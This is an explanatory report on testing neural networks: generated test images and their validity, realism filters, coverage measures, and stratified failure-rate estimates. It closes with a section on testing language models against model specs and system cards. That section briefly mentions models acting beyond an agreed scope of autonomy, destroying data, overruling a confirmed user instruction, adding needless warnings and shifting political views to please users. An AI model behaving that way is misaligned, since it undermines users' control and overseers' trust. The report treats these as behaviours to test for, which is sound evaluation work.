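HyNeA used about a hundredth as many runs as Mimicry but reduced the time by much less, because each gradient calculation has to pass back through the whole diffusion process. On faces, it took 221 seconds per test, compared with 52 for Mimicry.

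The last row of the table suggests that about a fifth of HyNeA's ImageNet failures were false alarms, although the estimate is rough. Twenty people judged 20 of HyNeA's pictures, 20 of Mimicry's and only 4 of GIFTbench's. Nobody judged the faces or the driving scenes. On faces, the researchers counted any change in the classifier's answer about the chosen attribute as a success for the tool. If HyNeA had erased a person's glasses, the classifier's new answer would have been correct but still counted as a success for the tool.

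The tester also cannot tell from the chosen wrong answer what in the picture caused the failure. Language-guided editing avoids this problem because the tester writes each change in words. The SeFaR experiments on the driving network used this method, so each failure came with a description of the requested change.

| Tool | What the search changes | What it needs from the tested model | What the tester learns |
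|---|---|---|---|
| DeepHyperion | Points on a curve or road | Outputs | Which combinations of named features contain failures |
| Mimicry | The mixture of two codes | Outputs | Where the answer changes between two classes |
| Detect | One channel of a code | Gradients, or outputs in the slow version | Which single feature affects the answer |
| HyNeA | A network attached to the generator | Gradients | That a nearby picture gets a chosen wrong answer |

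### What a search's failure rate measures

HyNeA changed the predictions of all three ImageNet classifiers on every attempt. This result can't be used to rank the classifiers or estimate their error rates in real use, because a search's success rate depends on its method and budget as well as on the model.

The rate also depends on what testers count. *Towards Assessing Deep Learning Test Input Generators* (Mzoughi, Haj Yahmed and colleagues, 2025) evaluates four tools on 1,000 correctly classified images from each of three datasets. One tool, DeepHunter, makes many altered versions of each image. On ImageNet, it found at least one failure for 34% of the original images, but only 2.3% of the altered images were failures. The same classifier can therefore look fragile or robust depending on which figure is reported.

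A very high failure rate can mean that the generator is broken. Sinvad, another of the four tools, searches the codes of a variational autoencoder (VAE), a pair of networks that compress an image into a code and rebuild the image from it. Its failure rate on ImageNet was 100% because the VAE could not produce images as detailed as ImageNet's. Some of its images were black, and no ImageNet label is correct for a black image.

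In the same study, results on digits poorly predicted results on photographs. AdvGAN, which learns to produce misleading changes in a single pass, succeeded on 99.1% of handwritten digits but only 32.0% of ImageNet photographs. Its time per image rose from 16 to 60 seconds, while DeepHunter's rose from 2 seconds to 18 minutes.

### Asking people what the pictures show

A search can produce a false alarm by making a picture that nobody can recognise, or by turning the starting picture into a clear picture of something else. Riccio and Tonella (2022), in *When and Why Test Generators for Deep Learning Produce Invalid Inputs*, measured both problems. They ran five tools, starting from handwritten 5s, 5s on house numbers, and ImageNet pictures of pizza. Each tool made 100 failures for each set of digits, and the four that could handle photographs made 20 for ImageNet. Two of the 220 participants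 judged each picture.

The first number in each table cell is the percentage of pictures that people could recognise as belonging to the task, excluding pictures on which the two judges disagreed. The second is the percentage of recognisable pictures that still had their original label.

| Tool | What it changes | Handwritten digits | House numbers | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepXplore | Pixels | 81 / 92 | 77 / 79 | 90 / 94 |
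| DLFuzz | Pixels, very slightly | 100 / 99 | 96 / 50 | 100 / 95 |
| Sinvad | Latent code | 100 / 58 | 90 / 9 | 60 / 83 |
| Feature Perturbations | Early layers of the generator | 99 / 54 | 81 / 46 | 100 / 100 |
| DeepJanus | Curves | 100 / 93 | 61 / 9 | Not tested |

Sinvad's pictures of house numbers were nearly always recognisable, but 91% of the recognisable ones no longer showed a 5. The classifier's new answer may have been correct in many of those cases, so counting every changed answer as a failure would have given an almost meaningless total.

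The pixel-based tools did better on handwritten digits because they made smaller changes, but they stay close to images that testers already have. Riccio and Tonella think Feature Perturbations did better than Sinvad on ImageNet because it kept its changes within the range of values that the generator had produced in training. Sinvad did much better here than in the comparison by Mzoughi and colleagues, who kept its VAE, while Riccio and Tonella gave it a stronger image generator for ImageNet.

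These results cover one starting class per dataset, and the ImageNet figures come from at most 20 pictures per tool. The study's definition of validity is also looser than someone testing a real product would want. People can recognise a cartoon of a pizza, but a cartoon is not a valid test input for a model that will only receive photographs.

### Filtering out invalid images automatically

Paying people to check every image is expensive, so researchers have tried to automate the check. In *Distribution-Aware Testing of Neural Networks Using Generative Models*, Dola, Dwyer and Soffa (2021) used a VAE trained on the same images as the classifier. A VAE usually reconstructs images less accurately when they differ from its training data. They chose a reconstruction threshold that separated handwritten digits from pictures of clothing, and rejected any test image on the wrong side of it.

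They applied this filter to tests from three white-box tools for eight digit classifiers. On average, it judged 42% of the tests invalid, including every image from one tool, DeepConcolic. They then built the filter into DeepXplore's search by changing its objective to

original objective + λ × probability of the image according to the VAE.

The new search accepted an image only if the classifier misclassified it and the VAE assigned it a high enough probability. Starting from the same images as before, it found 5.6 times as many valid tests for handwritten digits and 1.6 times as many for house numbers. The average time per valid test fell from 4.7 to 1.7 minutes.

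All of these counts depend on how the VAE classifies tests as valid or invalid. Dola and colleagues repeated the check with PixelCNN++, a different kind of generative model. The VAE had rejected under 1% of DLFuzz's tests for one digit classifier and between 36% and 46% for three others. PixelCNN++ rejected all of DLFuzz's tests for all four classifiers.

Riccio and Tonella compared this VAE filter and a similar one with people's judgements. Overall, the filters agreed with people on 78% of images, but the filter from Dola and colleagues rejected 59 of the 99 DLFuzz digits that people had recognised. Those digits had faint noise in their backgrounds, whereas every digit in the training data has a pure black background. Both filters rejected all 46 recognisable house numbers from DeepJanus, which were black and white instead of coloured.

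On ImageNet, both filters accepted every image. The judges had agreed on 10 of Sinvad's images, and in 4 of those they saw no real object. The VAEs had learned textures and edges from such varied photographs that they could rebuild a meaningless patchwork of those textures and edges. Neither filter checks the label, so an image labeled 5 passes even if it has become a perfect 1.

### Why a realism filter can remove the cases testers want

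A VAE filter measures whether an image resembles the collected data, but many generated tests are meant to go beyond that data. Suppose a driving dataset has 10,000 images, 50 of which show a vehicle close ahead, and a tester sets the filter to reject the 1% of the dataset that the VAE reconstructs worst. The VAE was trained on few images of close vehicles, so all 50 could be among the 100 rejected. The filter would accept 99% of the collected data, as intended, but could also reject every generated test of a requirement about close vehicles.

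Testers can check for this by running the filter on real images of each rare condition and reporting the rejection rate for each. If they have no such images, they can have people inspect a sample of the images the filter rejects. They can also use the filter to decide which images people should check first, without deleting any.

Some searches also use the model under test as a filter. Merabishvili and colleagues discard a starting image if the classifier mislabels it or has too little confidence in its label, and HyNeA's ImageNet tests must start from an image that the classifier labels correctly. This rule removes many bad images with little effort. But if the generator produces a clear 4 and the classifier labels it a 9, the rule discards a genuine failure before the search begins. Testers should set such images aside for people to judge.

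### Pulling codes towards the average

StyleGAN has a setting called truncation that makes pictures more typical. It moves a code w towards the average code w̄:

new code = w̄ + ψ(w − w̄).

The code stays the same at ψ = 1 and keeps 60% of its distance from the average at ψ = 0.6. Merabishvili and colleagues measured how ψ affects boundary tests of small image classifiers. For each setting, they collected 25 pictures on which the classifier had changed its answer, and two people judged whether each picture was still a valid example of its original class. They defined diversity as the average perceptual difference between the valid pictures.

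| Images | Valid, ψ = 1 | Valid, ψ = 0.6 | Valid, ψ = 0.5 | Diversity, ψ = 1 | Diversity, ψ = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 44% | 80% | 68% | 0.194 | 0.152 |
| Clothing | 92% | 96% | 100% | 0.240 | 0.166 |
| CIFAR-10 photographs | 52% | 68% | 64% | 0.424 | 0.383 |

Moderate truncation clearly helped on handwritten digits, where the number of valid pictures rose from 11 to 20 out of 25. On CIFAR-10 it rose from 13 to 17, which could easily be chance. The pictures became less varied in all three datasets, since an unusual digit, for example, has a code far from the average. A realism filter has the same trade-off.

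The researchers also tried an adaptive setting that truncates a code only as far as needed for the picture to pass the initial checks. On handwritten digits, it produced 15 valid failures from 161 starting codes, while the fixed setting of 0.6 produced 20 from 455. Diversity was also higher, at 0.252. But on CIFAR-10, it produced 13 valid failures from 255 codes, hardly better than the 13 from 275 without truncation.

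An even simpler search lowers ψ, without mixing codes, until the classifier changes its answer. The paper's abstract states that mixing codes gives a higher rate of failures than truncation alone, but the results for clothing contradict this. Truncation alone produced 25 valid failures from 93 starting codes, or 27%, while the best rate from mixing was 13%.

### When a failure mode is worth acting on

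A developer can do little with a single misread picture. A failure mode is a describable class of inputs on which a model fails unusually often, and it should pass five checks before a team spends months on it. One example is the driving network's tendency to accelerate behind green vehicles, which the SeFaR experiments exposed.

1. **It is valid.** People who do not know the network's output confirm that the pictures show a close vehicle in the same lane and could occur on the road.
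2. **It is describable.** Someone can write "a green vehicle close ahead" and other people can use those words to sort new pictures correctly.
3. **It is repeatable on fresh inputs.** The network also fails unusually often on new pictures made from the description.
4. **It is reproducible on real data.** The network makes the same mistake on recordings of actual green vehicles.
5. **It is consequential.** The mistake happens often enough, or does enough damage, to matter to the people who use the car.

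Fresh inputs are necessary because a search returns only the inputs on which the network failed. Suppose it finds 20 failures and 12 of them show green vehicles. The network may fail more often when vehicles are green, or the generator may just produce many green vehicles. To find out, testers could generate 200 new scenes without searching and make a green and a grey version of each. If the network accelerates in 80 of the green versions and 10 of the grey ones, colour is very probably the cause. This resembles choosing a model by its validation score and then measuring its error on a separate test set.

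The next table shows how far the studies in this section went. For DeepHyperion it lists what the tool's design provides.

| Study or tool | Valid | Describable | Repeatable | Real data | Consequential |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepHyperion | Limits on the shapes | Named features | One input per cell | Redrawn digits, simulated roads | Car leaves its lane |
| Detect | AI judge, compared with people | Named features | Partly: channels that affected more than one face | No | No |
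| HyNeA | People, for ImageNet only | No | No | No | No |
| Merabishvili and colleagues | Two people | Only the pair of classes | No | No | No |
| Dola and colleagues | Automatic filter | No | No | No | No |
| Riccio and Tonella | 220 people | No | No | No | No |
| Mzoughi and colleagues | Similarity to the original | No | No | No | No |

Most of these researchers set out to compare generators, so not all the gaps are faults in their work. But the number of failures a tool finds is weak evidence that it would help a developer. HyNeA's team repeated their ImageNet experiment with five more random seeds and got very similar results, which shows that the search is reliable but not that the classifiers have a weakness anyone could name or look for.

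The later checks often depend on having a description of the failure as well as a folder of misread pictures. A team that knows its network has trouble with green vehicles can search its recordings for them, or park a green van on a test track. Even a failure that appears in real recordings may not be worth fixing. If the acceleration is negligible, or another system in the car always brakes in time, the developers may have more urgent problems.

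## Measuring coverage and estimating failure rates

A search can find many failures and still leave some conditions untested, and the number of failures it finds does not measure how often the model will fail in use. Testers need a coverage measure to identify the untested conditions. To estimate the failure rate, they also need an operational profile, which records how often each condition occurs in use.

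### Counting conditions and pairs

Suppose testers describe the operational domain with ten attributes, such as weather, light and road type, and give each attribute three values. The simplest coverage measure is the share of the 30 values that appear in at least one test. Three tests can reach 100% if no two of them use the same value for any attribute.

Those tests still leave out nearly every combination. The ten attributes have 3¹⁰ = 59,049 combinations, far too many to test. But they form only 45 pairs, each with 3 × 3 = 9 pairs of values, which makes 405 pairs of values in total. Each test contains 45 of these, so the three tests contain 135, and their pairwise coverage is 33%. Covering every pair takes at least nine tests, and in practice a few more. For three-way coverage, there are 3,240 triples of values to cover.

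Some pairs are impossible, such as snow at 30 °C. Testers have to remove these from the total, or coverage can never reach 100%.

One test of each pair is too few for a network, so testers can require many more. Each test covers 45 pairs, so about 2,700 well-chosen tests could cover every pair 300 times. If all 300 tests of a pair pass, the zero-failure formula gives an upper bound of about 1% on that pair's failure rate. This bound applies to the mix of other conditions in those tests.

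### Coverage of features that a network has learned

Counting named conditions requires someone to label the weather, light and road in every image. Byun, Rayadurgam and Heimdahl, in *Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks*, avoid this by using the codes of a VAE. Their measure, manifold combination coverage, works as follows:

1. The VAE converts each test image into a code of d numbers.
2. The tester cuts the range of each number into k intervals that contain equal shares of the training images. This divides the latent space into kᵈ cells.
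3. Coverage is the number of cells that contain at least one test image, divided by kᵈ.

In a demonstration with handwritten digits, the researchers encoded each image as two numbers and divided each number's range into ten intervals, giving 100 cells. A suite of 45 images covered 34 of them. The researchers had deliberately left out every 2 and 6. When they decoded points from empty cells into images, some showed a 2 or a 6, and another showed a 0 in a style missing from the suite. A tester can therefore discover missing kinds of input without specifying them beforehand.

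The number of cells grows quickly as codes get longer. For their main experiments, Byun and colleagues used codes of seven numbers, each divided into five or six intervals, which gives 78,125 or 279,936 cells. A suite of 10,000 images could cover at most 13% of the cells in the first case and 4% in the second.

*Input Distribution Coverage* (Dola, Dwyer and Soffa, 2023) counts combinations of only a few of the code's numbers at a time. With nine numbers and 20 intervals for each, there are 512 billion cells but at most 672,000 triples of intervals. The method, IDC, also ignores any number that carries almost no information about the image and any combination too improbable to matter.

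Before measuring coverage, IDC discards test images that do not resemble the training data. *TEASMA* (2023) points out that white-box measures also count images outside the training distribution. IDC's filter stops meaningless images from raising the coverage score, but like other realism filters, it may reject valid images of rare conditions.

CIT4DNN uses the same idea to generate tests (Dola, McDaniel and colleagues, 2024, *Generating Diverse and Rare Inputs for Neural Networks*). It builds a list of codes that together contain every feasible triple of intervals, then turns each code into a picture. For handwritten digits, this took about 14,700 pictures.

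The tool can also search for unusual images. A VAE's codes roughly follow a normal distribution in every dimension, so a code's distance from the centre indicates how rare it is. The table compares images from the central 99% of the distribution with images from an outer shell containing about 0.01% of it. A failure here means two networks trained for the same task gave different answers.

| Images | Failures, central 99% | Failures, rare shell |
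|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 768 of 14,658 (5.2%) | 3,145 of 16,073 (19.6%) |
| Clothing | 4,341 of 17,777 (24.4%) | 4,953 of 18,366 (27.0%) |

Two networks may disagree because the picture is ambiguous. Dola and colleagues' main check of realism used only the central 99%, so unrecognisable digits could account for part of the increase. *Generating Realistic, Diverse, and Fault-Revealing Inputs with Latent Space Interpolation* (2025) also objects that CIT4DNN looks for rare inputs instead of a model's weaknesses, and rare inputs may not reveal those weaknesses. The clothing results support this objection, since the networks disagreed only slightly more often on rare pictures.

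All three methods depend on the data that trained the VAE. If that data has no snow driving, a test suite could cover every combination of codes and still contain no snow. The latent dimensions are also unlabeled, and the IDC paper states that no method can yet reliably identify the features in a latent space. Testers who know which conditions matter should therefore count those conditions directly and use latent coverage to look for gaps they did not anticipate.

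### Choosing which images to label

A team may have a large pool of unlabelled images and enough money to label only a few of them. Aghababaeyan, Abdellatif and colleagues (2024), in *DeepGD*, choose a set that is both hard for the classifier and varied. They measure the classifier's uncertainty about an image by

1 − Σ pᵢ²,

where pᵢ is the probability it gives to class i. If it gives two classes 0.5 each, the score is 0.5. If it gives them 0.98 and 0.02, the score is about 0.04.

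DeepGD uses a separate pretrained network to convert each picture into a list of visual features. These lists form the rows of a matrix F, and the diversity of the set is det(FFᵀ), the squared volume of the shape that the rows span. For two lists of length 1 at an angle θ, this equals sin²θ, which is 1 at a right angle and only 0.03 at 10 degrees. A genetic algorithm combines and changes candidate sets to find ones with high uncertainty and high diversity.

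The DeepGD paper groups misclassified images with similar features and counts each group as one fault, because many wrong answers may have the same cause. It compares DeepGD with nine other methods on five classifiers and four datasets. DeepGD's fault detection rate was up to 4 percentage points higher than the second-best method's and up to 14 points higher than that of the worst black-box method other than random selection. White-box coverage methods did poorly.

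These fault counts may favour DeepGD because it selects images with varied features, which tend to fall into more groups even if the groups do not have separate causes. DeepGD may also miss mistakes that a classifier makes with high confidence. Li, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Distance-Aware Test Input Selection for Deep Neural Networks*, report that their own method, DATIS, beat 15 others at selecting images that reveal faults, so the best method is not settled.

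### Whether higher coverage finds more failures

If coverage predicts fault detection, a suite with higher coverage should expose more failures than another suite of the same size. The sizes must match because adding any tests, even random ones, tends to raise both coverage and the number of failures. The IDC paper reports a positive correlation between its coverage measure and the number of tests that reveal faults, but this does not show that coverage predicts failures better than suite size does.

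Byun and colleagues controlled for size. They used nine networks, three each for recognising handwritten digits, classifying CIFAR-10 photographs and steering a car. From a large pool of images in random order, they kept each one that increased coverage, up to a limit of 10,000. They also tried prioritisation, which selects the images the network is most uncertain about. The table gives the percentage of selected images that caused failures for two of the networks. The ranges cover two settings of manifold coverage.

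| Network | Random choice | Manifold coverage | Most uncertain first |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet, CIFAR-10 | 11.2 | 11.3–11.6 | 43.3 |
| Network-in-Network, steering | 17.4 | 50.0–65.0 | 78.3 |

Manifold coverage was useful for steering, where the test images came from different circumstances than the training images, but it made almost no difference for this CIFAR-10 network. On digits and photographs, no measure based only on the network's structure was meaningfully better than random choice. Prioritisation was much more effective, but it found fewer failures when each prioritised image also had to increase coverage.

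However, prioritisation distorts the mix of images. One score measures how closely the mix of classes matches the training data, where 1 is a perfect match. Prioritisation lowered this score from 0.985 to 0.897 for the CIFAR-10 network in the table, while manifold coverage raised the corresponding score on the steering data from about 0.64 to 0.80. Starting with the most uncertain images therefore suits a team that wants failures to investigate, but a team that wants a balanced suite has more reason to use coverage.

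### The dispute over neuron coverage

*DeepXplore* (2017) introduced neuron coverage, the share of neurons whose output exceeds a chosen threshold on at least one test input. It argued that each neuron tends to detect a particular feature, so activating more neurons should test more of what the network has learned. With a threshold of 0.75, the 10,000 MNIST test images covered 57.7%, 76.4% and 83.6% of the neurons in three networks. *DeepXplore* showed that neuron coverage was a better measure than the share of program code executed, but code coverage is a weak baseline because a network runs essentially the same code for every input.

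Byun and colleagues point out that the score depends on design choices unrelated to the quality of the tests. A sigmoid neuron always has a positive output, so with a threshold of zero, one image would cover nearly all the neurons in a sigmoid network. The same image would cover far fewer in a network of tanh neurons, whose outputs can be negative. They also cite earlier work in which higher neuron coverage was associated with fewer failures and less natural-looking images.

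Yuan, Pang and Wang (2021), in *Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing*, accept that neuron coverage has little correlation with the quality of a test suite. They propose to fix this by measuring how the outputs of a whole layer vary together. For a layer with m neurons, their neural coverage, or NLC, is

(1/m²) Σ |cov(nᵢ, nⱼ)|,

where the sum is over all pairs of neurons and includes each neuron's own variance. The total for the network is the sum over its layers. In their experiments, using NLC to guide changes to images exposed more errors and more varied ones.

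*Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"* (Kim, Humbatova and colleagues, 2026) shows that NLC can fall when testers add tests. If two tests give a neuron outputs of 10 and −10, the variance is 100. Adding two tests with outputs of 5 and −5 lowers it to 62.5, even though the first two tests are still in the suite. Yuan and colleagues had proposed ignoring any test that lowers the score, but the result then depends on the order of the tests. If the outputs of 5 and −5 come first, the tool keeps all four tests and the score ends at 62.5 instead of 100. In Kim and colleagues' experiments, changing the order lowered NLC by up to 10.42%.

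NLC also has no maximum, so testers cannot use it to decide when to stop. Kim and colleagues question the evidence for NLC too, because the original experiments assumed that a more diverse test suite must have higher coverage. That assumption may be false, since coverage and diversity are different properties.

The dispute was still open when Guo and colleagues published their survey in 2025, and newer results suggest that the choice of measure mainly affects running time. *FuzzInsight* (Vekariya, Faghih and Pretschner, 2026) used seven coverage measures to guide the search for image changes that cause errors, in 84 setups across four datasets. The fastest measure took about two hours on average and the slowest more than two days, but none was consistently the most effective.

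Retraining on the images they found raised accuracy on held-out altered images by an average of 77.5 percentage points and lowered accuracy on the original test images by 0.4 points. The held-out images came from the same kinds of alteration, so the improvement may not extend to other kinds. Every one of the 84 setups used a coverage measure, so the comparison does not show whether coverage guidance is better than none.

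Many of the published tools for these measures are also unavailable, broken or hard to set up, according to Kao, Burnham and colleagues (2026) in *ADEPT*. Their tool runs neuron coverage, IDC and several other measures through one interface, which should make fair comparisons easier.

High neuron coverage is currently poor evidence that a test suite is thorough. Regardless of the dispute over neuron coverage, measuring coverage of named conditions can at least identify what a suite leaves untested. For example, if no test includes a snow-covered sign, the suite provides no direct evidence about how the model handles one.

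### From failures in tests to failures in use

The share of tests that a model fails depends on which tests the team chose. Wiesbrock (2026), in *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains*, illustrates this with a classifier that recognises 95% of cats and 85% of dogs. Its measured accuracy is 94% on a test set of 900 cats and 100 dogs, but 86% on a set of 100 cats and 900 dogs. If users photograph four cats for every three dogs, roughly the ratio of cats to dogs in Germany, the accuracy in use is 90.7%.

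A suite built to find failures has the same problem in a stronger form, because it concentrates on whatever the model handles badly. Testers can correct for this by dividing the operational domain into conditions, measuring the failure rate in each, and calculating

failure rate in use = Σ fᵢ rᵢ,

where fᵢ is how often condition i occurs and rᵢ is the model's failure rate in it. This is a stratified estimate. Suppose a driving model faces three conditions:

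| Condition | Frequency in use | Failure rate | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear day | 0.90 | 0.1% | 0.09% |
| Rain | 0.09 | 2% | 0.18% |
| Snow | 0.01 | 20% | 0.20% |

The failure rate in use is 0.47%. A team that tests the three conditions equally sees failures in about 7.4% of its tests, nearly 16 times the rate in use. Snow makes up 1% of use but causes 43% of the failures, so it is an obvious place to start improving the model.

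However, snow is not where most tests should go if the aim is to estimate the overall rate. With nᵢ independent tests of condition i, the standard error of the estimate is

√(Σ fᵢ² rᵢ(1 − rᵢ) / nᵢ).

With 1,000 tests of each condition, the standard error is about 0.10 percentage points. Dividing the 3,000 tests in proportion to fᵢ√(rᵢ(1 − rᵢ)) minimizes the standard error, lowering it to about 0.08 percentage points. This division assigns about 1,894 tests to clear days, 839 to rain and 266 to snow. Clear days need so many tests because the sum multiplies any error in their failure rate by 0.90. Testers would need a small pilot to get rough values for the failure rates.

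### Weighting individual tests

Testers can get the same estimate by giving each test a weight. If condition i makes up a share fᵢ of use and a share qᵢ of the tests, each of its tests has the weight fᵢ/qᵢ. The importance-weighted failure rate is

(sum of the weights of the failed tests) / (sum of the weights of all tests).

With 1,000 tests of each condition, every qᵢ is 1/3, and the weights are 2.7 for clear days, 0.27 for rain and 0.03 for snow. If the model fails 1, 20 and 200 tests, the estimate is

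(1 × 2.7 + 20 × 0.27 + 200 × 0.03) / 3,000 = 14.1 / 3,000 = 0.47%.

A failure on a clear day counts as much as 90 failures in snow. If the model had failed two clear-day tests instead of one, the estimate would rise to 0.56%.

The weights only work if testers know how likely they were to select each kind of input. A search that chooses inputs based on the model's outputs does not provide that probability, so when it finds a failure mode, testers have to measure how often that failure occurs in fresh, randomly drawn images.

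### A reliability model built from small cells

Dong, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance*, apply the stratified sum to thousands of tiny regions. Their method combines an operational profile with robustness, meaning how well the model's answer withstands small changes to an input. It has four steps:

1. Divide the possible inputs into cells so small that every input in a cell should have the same correct label.
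2. Use collected data to estimate how often an input falls in each cell.
3. Sample inputs within each cell and measure how often the model gives the wrong label.
4. Multiply each cell's frequency by its failure rate, add the results, and calculate the uncertainty of the total.

The third step compares answers with the correct label because a classifier that always answers "dog" is perfectly robust but not reliable.

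The researchers first tried the method on artificial data whose inputs are points in a square divided into up to 250,000 cells. Its estimates were well below the classifiers' ordinary test errors.

| Dataset | Test error | Estimated failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| Main example | 1.80% | 0.49% |
| Sparse training data | 8.00% | 0.83% |
| Dense training data | 0.79% | 0.52% |

One likely cause of the gap is how the method labels cells that contain no collected data. It samples the classifier's predictions in the cell and treats the most common one as correct. If the classifier is wrong throughout the cell, the method records no errors there. Sparse data leaves more cells empty, and the gap was largest for the sparse dataset.

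Images have far too many cells to test them all, so Dong and colleagues use a VAE to compress images into shorter codes, estimate cell frequencies from those codes, and test a random sample of cells. Their estimate is Σ wᵢrᵢ / Σ wᵢ, where wᵢ is the estimated frequency of a sampled cell. This would be correct if the cells were chosen without regard to frequency, but each cell surrounds a collected image, and the method assumes that the collected images already reflect how often each kind of image occurs in use. Common kinds of image therefore supply more cells, and weighting those cells by frequency appears to count frequency twice.

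The researchers acknowledge that the assumption about the collected images may be false, because developers often balance training data so that the model learns every class. A driving dataset with equal numbers of red, yellow and green lights does not show how often a car encounters each color. The method helps structure the calculation, but its results depend on labels and frequencies that are hard to obtain for images.

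### Modelling how often conditions occur together

A profile needs the frequency of each combination of conditions, and nobody can estimate 59,049 of those by hand. In September 2026, Wiesbrock proposed a method that needs much less information. Testers list the objects and conditions in the operational domain, with their possible values. They specify how often each value occurs on its own, and write functions that describe how one attribute affects another, such as how the season affects the temperature. An algorithm uses these to calculate the probability of every combination. If the testers change one frequency, it recalculates the rest.

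Conditions are rarely independent, and assuming that they are can distort the estimated failure rate. Suppose 30% of driving takes place at night and 20% in rain. If the two were independent, 6% of driving would be on rainy nights. If the true figure is 10% and the model fails 5% of the time on rainy nights, they contribute 0.5 percentage points to the overall failure rate, but an estimate that assumes independence would put their contribution at 0.3.

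Wiesbrock demonstrates the method with a model of the conditions a driverless train might meet. The model describes a track as a series of sections, each with a length, a curvature and a direction, and gives each signal a state and a position. To make a test, the program draws a combination, such as a short, sharp left-hand curve with a signal nearby, then picks exact distances from the corresponding ranges. Someone still has to turn this description into an image or a simulation.

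Testers should keep dividing a condition until the model's failure rate is about the same throughout it. If the model fails on wet snow but not on dry snow, a single failure rate for snow is correct only if the tests contain the two in the same proportions as in actual use. Wiesbrock concedes that testers can hardly do this systematically, but argues that even a rough statistical model is better than none. He reports that rough models did significantly better than combinatorial tests in earlier experiments.

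A pairwise suite deliberately contains about as many snowy scenes as clear ones. This helps it reach rare combinations of conditions, but makes its raw failure rate a misleading estimate of the failure rate in use. A team can use both a pairwise suite and one that matches real use, or it can run enough tests in every condition and weight the results by the operational profile, which gives how often each condition occurs in use.

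### When the frequencies or the images are wrong

An error in a guessed frequency can change the estimated failure rate more than thousands of extra tests would. In the driving example, if snow makes up 3% of use instead of 1%, and clear days 88% instead of 90%, the estimate rises from 0.47% to 0.87%. The standard error does not include this uncertainty because it is calculated as if the frequencies were known. Testers should repeat the calculation with the lowest and highest plausible frequencies and report the range.

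The profile can also omit conditions altogether. Kläs, Jöckel and colleagues (2022), in *Integrating Testing and Operation-related Quantitative Evidences in Assurance Cases to Argue Safety*, make the cautious assumption that the model always fails outside the domain that testers sampled. If r is the failure rate inside the domain and u is the share of use outside it, the overall rate is at most

r(1 − u) + u.

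They consider a model that must miss no more than 0.2% of stop signs in Germany. If the car never leaves the domain, a test of 100,000 signs can show this with 99.99% confidence only if the model misses at most 148. If 0.05% of use falls outside the domain, for example because the car crosses into France or the signs get a new design, the permitted failure rate inside the domain drops to about 0.15%. In the driving example, an unlisted 0.5% of use would raise the bound from 0.47% to 0.97%. Estimating u usually requires some expert judgement, because the tests don't measure it.

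An omission within a condition is harder to notice. The failure rate for "vehicle close ahead" of the driving network that often accelerated behind green vehicles would depend on the share of green vehicles in the test suite. Correcting for snow or rain would not remove this dependence.

Generated images add another source of error. Suppose 0.5% of the clear-day images are invalid and cause false alarms. The measured failure rate for clear days then rises from 0.1% to about 0.6%, and the estimate for all conditions rises from 0.47% to 0.92%. The same share of false alarms in snow would add only 0.005 percentage points to the overall estimate. Images that are too easy lower the estimate. If the generator draws only light snow and the model fails on 5% of those images instead of 20%, the overall estimate falls from 0.47% to 0.32%.

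Generating more images from the same source narrows the confidence interval around the wrong value. To measure the error, testers need some real, labelled images from each condition, starting with the most common conditions, where a small difference in the failure rate changes the total most. If they have no real images of snow, they can report the failure rate on generated snow separately instead of presenting the total as a failure rate measured in use.

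## Testing language models against published statements of behaviour

Testers of a driving network have to write most of its requirements themselves, but developers of the large language models behind chatbots have published long statements about behaviour that outsiders can test. Some are guidelines, often called model specs, which set out what a model should do. Others are system cards, which accompany a new model and report what its developer found in testing.

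OpenAI publishes a Model Spec, and Anthropic publishes a constitution for its Claude models. They were the only two companies with such guidelines when Chan reviewed them in *Transparency into Model Spec Adherence*. Microsoft published its own rulebook in September 2026, according to *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (Constantin, 2026).

A failed test means something different for a behaviour specification than for a system card. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes the Spec as a target, usually written up to three months ahead of the models' actual behaviour. A model that violates the Spec has missed that target, but the failure doesn't make the Spec a false claim by OpenAI. If a model behaves differently from what its system card reports, the developer's finding was wrong or doesn't hold outside the evaluation that produced it.

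The wording of a statement also determines how many failures a tester needs to contradict it. One bad answer violates "never do this" but is consistent with "the model refused 99% of these requests". To contradict the second statement, a tester needs a sample large enough to estimate the refusal rate.

System cards often do not match developers' behaviour guidelines. For example, OpenAI's Spec covers acting within an agreed scope of autonomy. Chan points out that the system card for the coding model GPT-5.3 Codex discusses how the model avoids destroying data but does not clearly evaluate whether it stops to ask for approval when it should. Chan wants system cards to report a result for every behaviour in the guidelines, or to explain why there is none. Developers might respond by making their guidelines vaguer or leaving out the difficult behaviours.

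### Guidance that relies on judgement

Users and developers can override the Spec's defaults but not its hard rules, such as the one against helping to make a bomb. A hard rule is fairly simple to test, but a test of a default must include the precondition that nobody in the conversation has asked for different behaviour.

Some older defaults were easy to check. Under the April 2025 Model Spec, models were supposed to keep most refusals to a single sentence, which a program can check by counting sentences. In October 2026, OpenAI reorganised the Spec around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. It also removed most of the detailed style guidance, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). OpenAI's announcement, *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*,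 explains that models need good judgement in situations their instructions do not address.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, quotes an example about a user who might later regret sending an angry email. The model can mention the possible regret "when appropriate", but it must not treat its prediction of the user's decision as a decision the user has already made. Testing this directly would require defining which emails a user would regret and which warnings are appropriate. Testers might disagree about whether the same warning should pass as helpful or fail as patronising.

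Testers can still derive narrower requirements. For example, if the user has read the warning and confirms the instruction, the model shall send the email unchanged. Testing this requirement would catch a model that overrules the user, but not one that gives needless warnings. Under the new Spec, the model should also not adopt a political perspective just because it expects the user to like it. A tester could ask the same factual question with and without a hint about the user's politics and check that the facts in the answer stay the same. The comparison would have to ignore tone, which the Spec allows the model to adapt.

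Mowshowitz considers the reorganised version similar to the old one in practice, but complains that many of its new examples have obvious answers and do not show how to settle difficult cases. This matters for testing because a worked example of a borderline case gives testers a hard case with a known answer.

### OpenAI's own test suite

In March 2026, before the reorganisation, OpenAI released a set of tests for the Spec. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) describes 596 short conversations covering 225 clauses. Each conversation has its own rubric explaining what counts as compliance. In one, the developer has told the model to reply only with a single haiku and the user asks for three, so the model complies only if it writes one.

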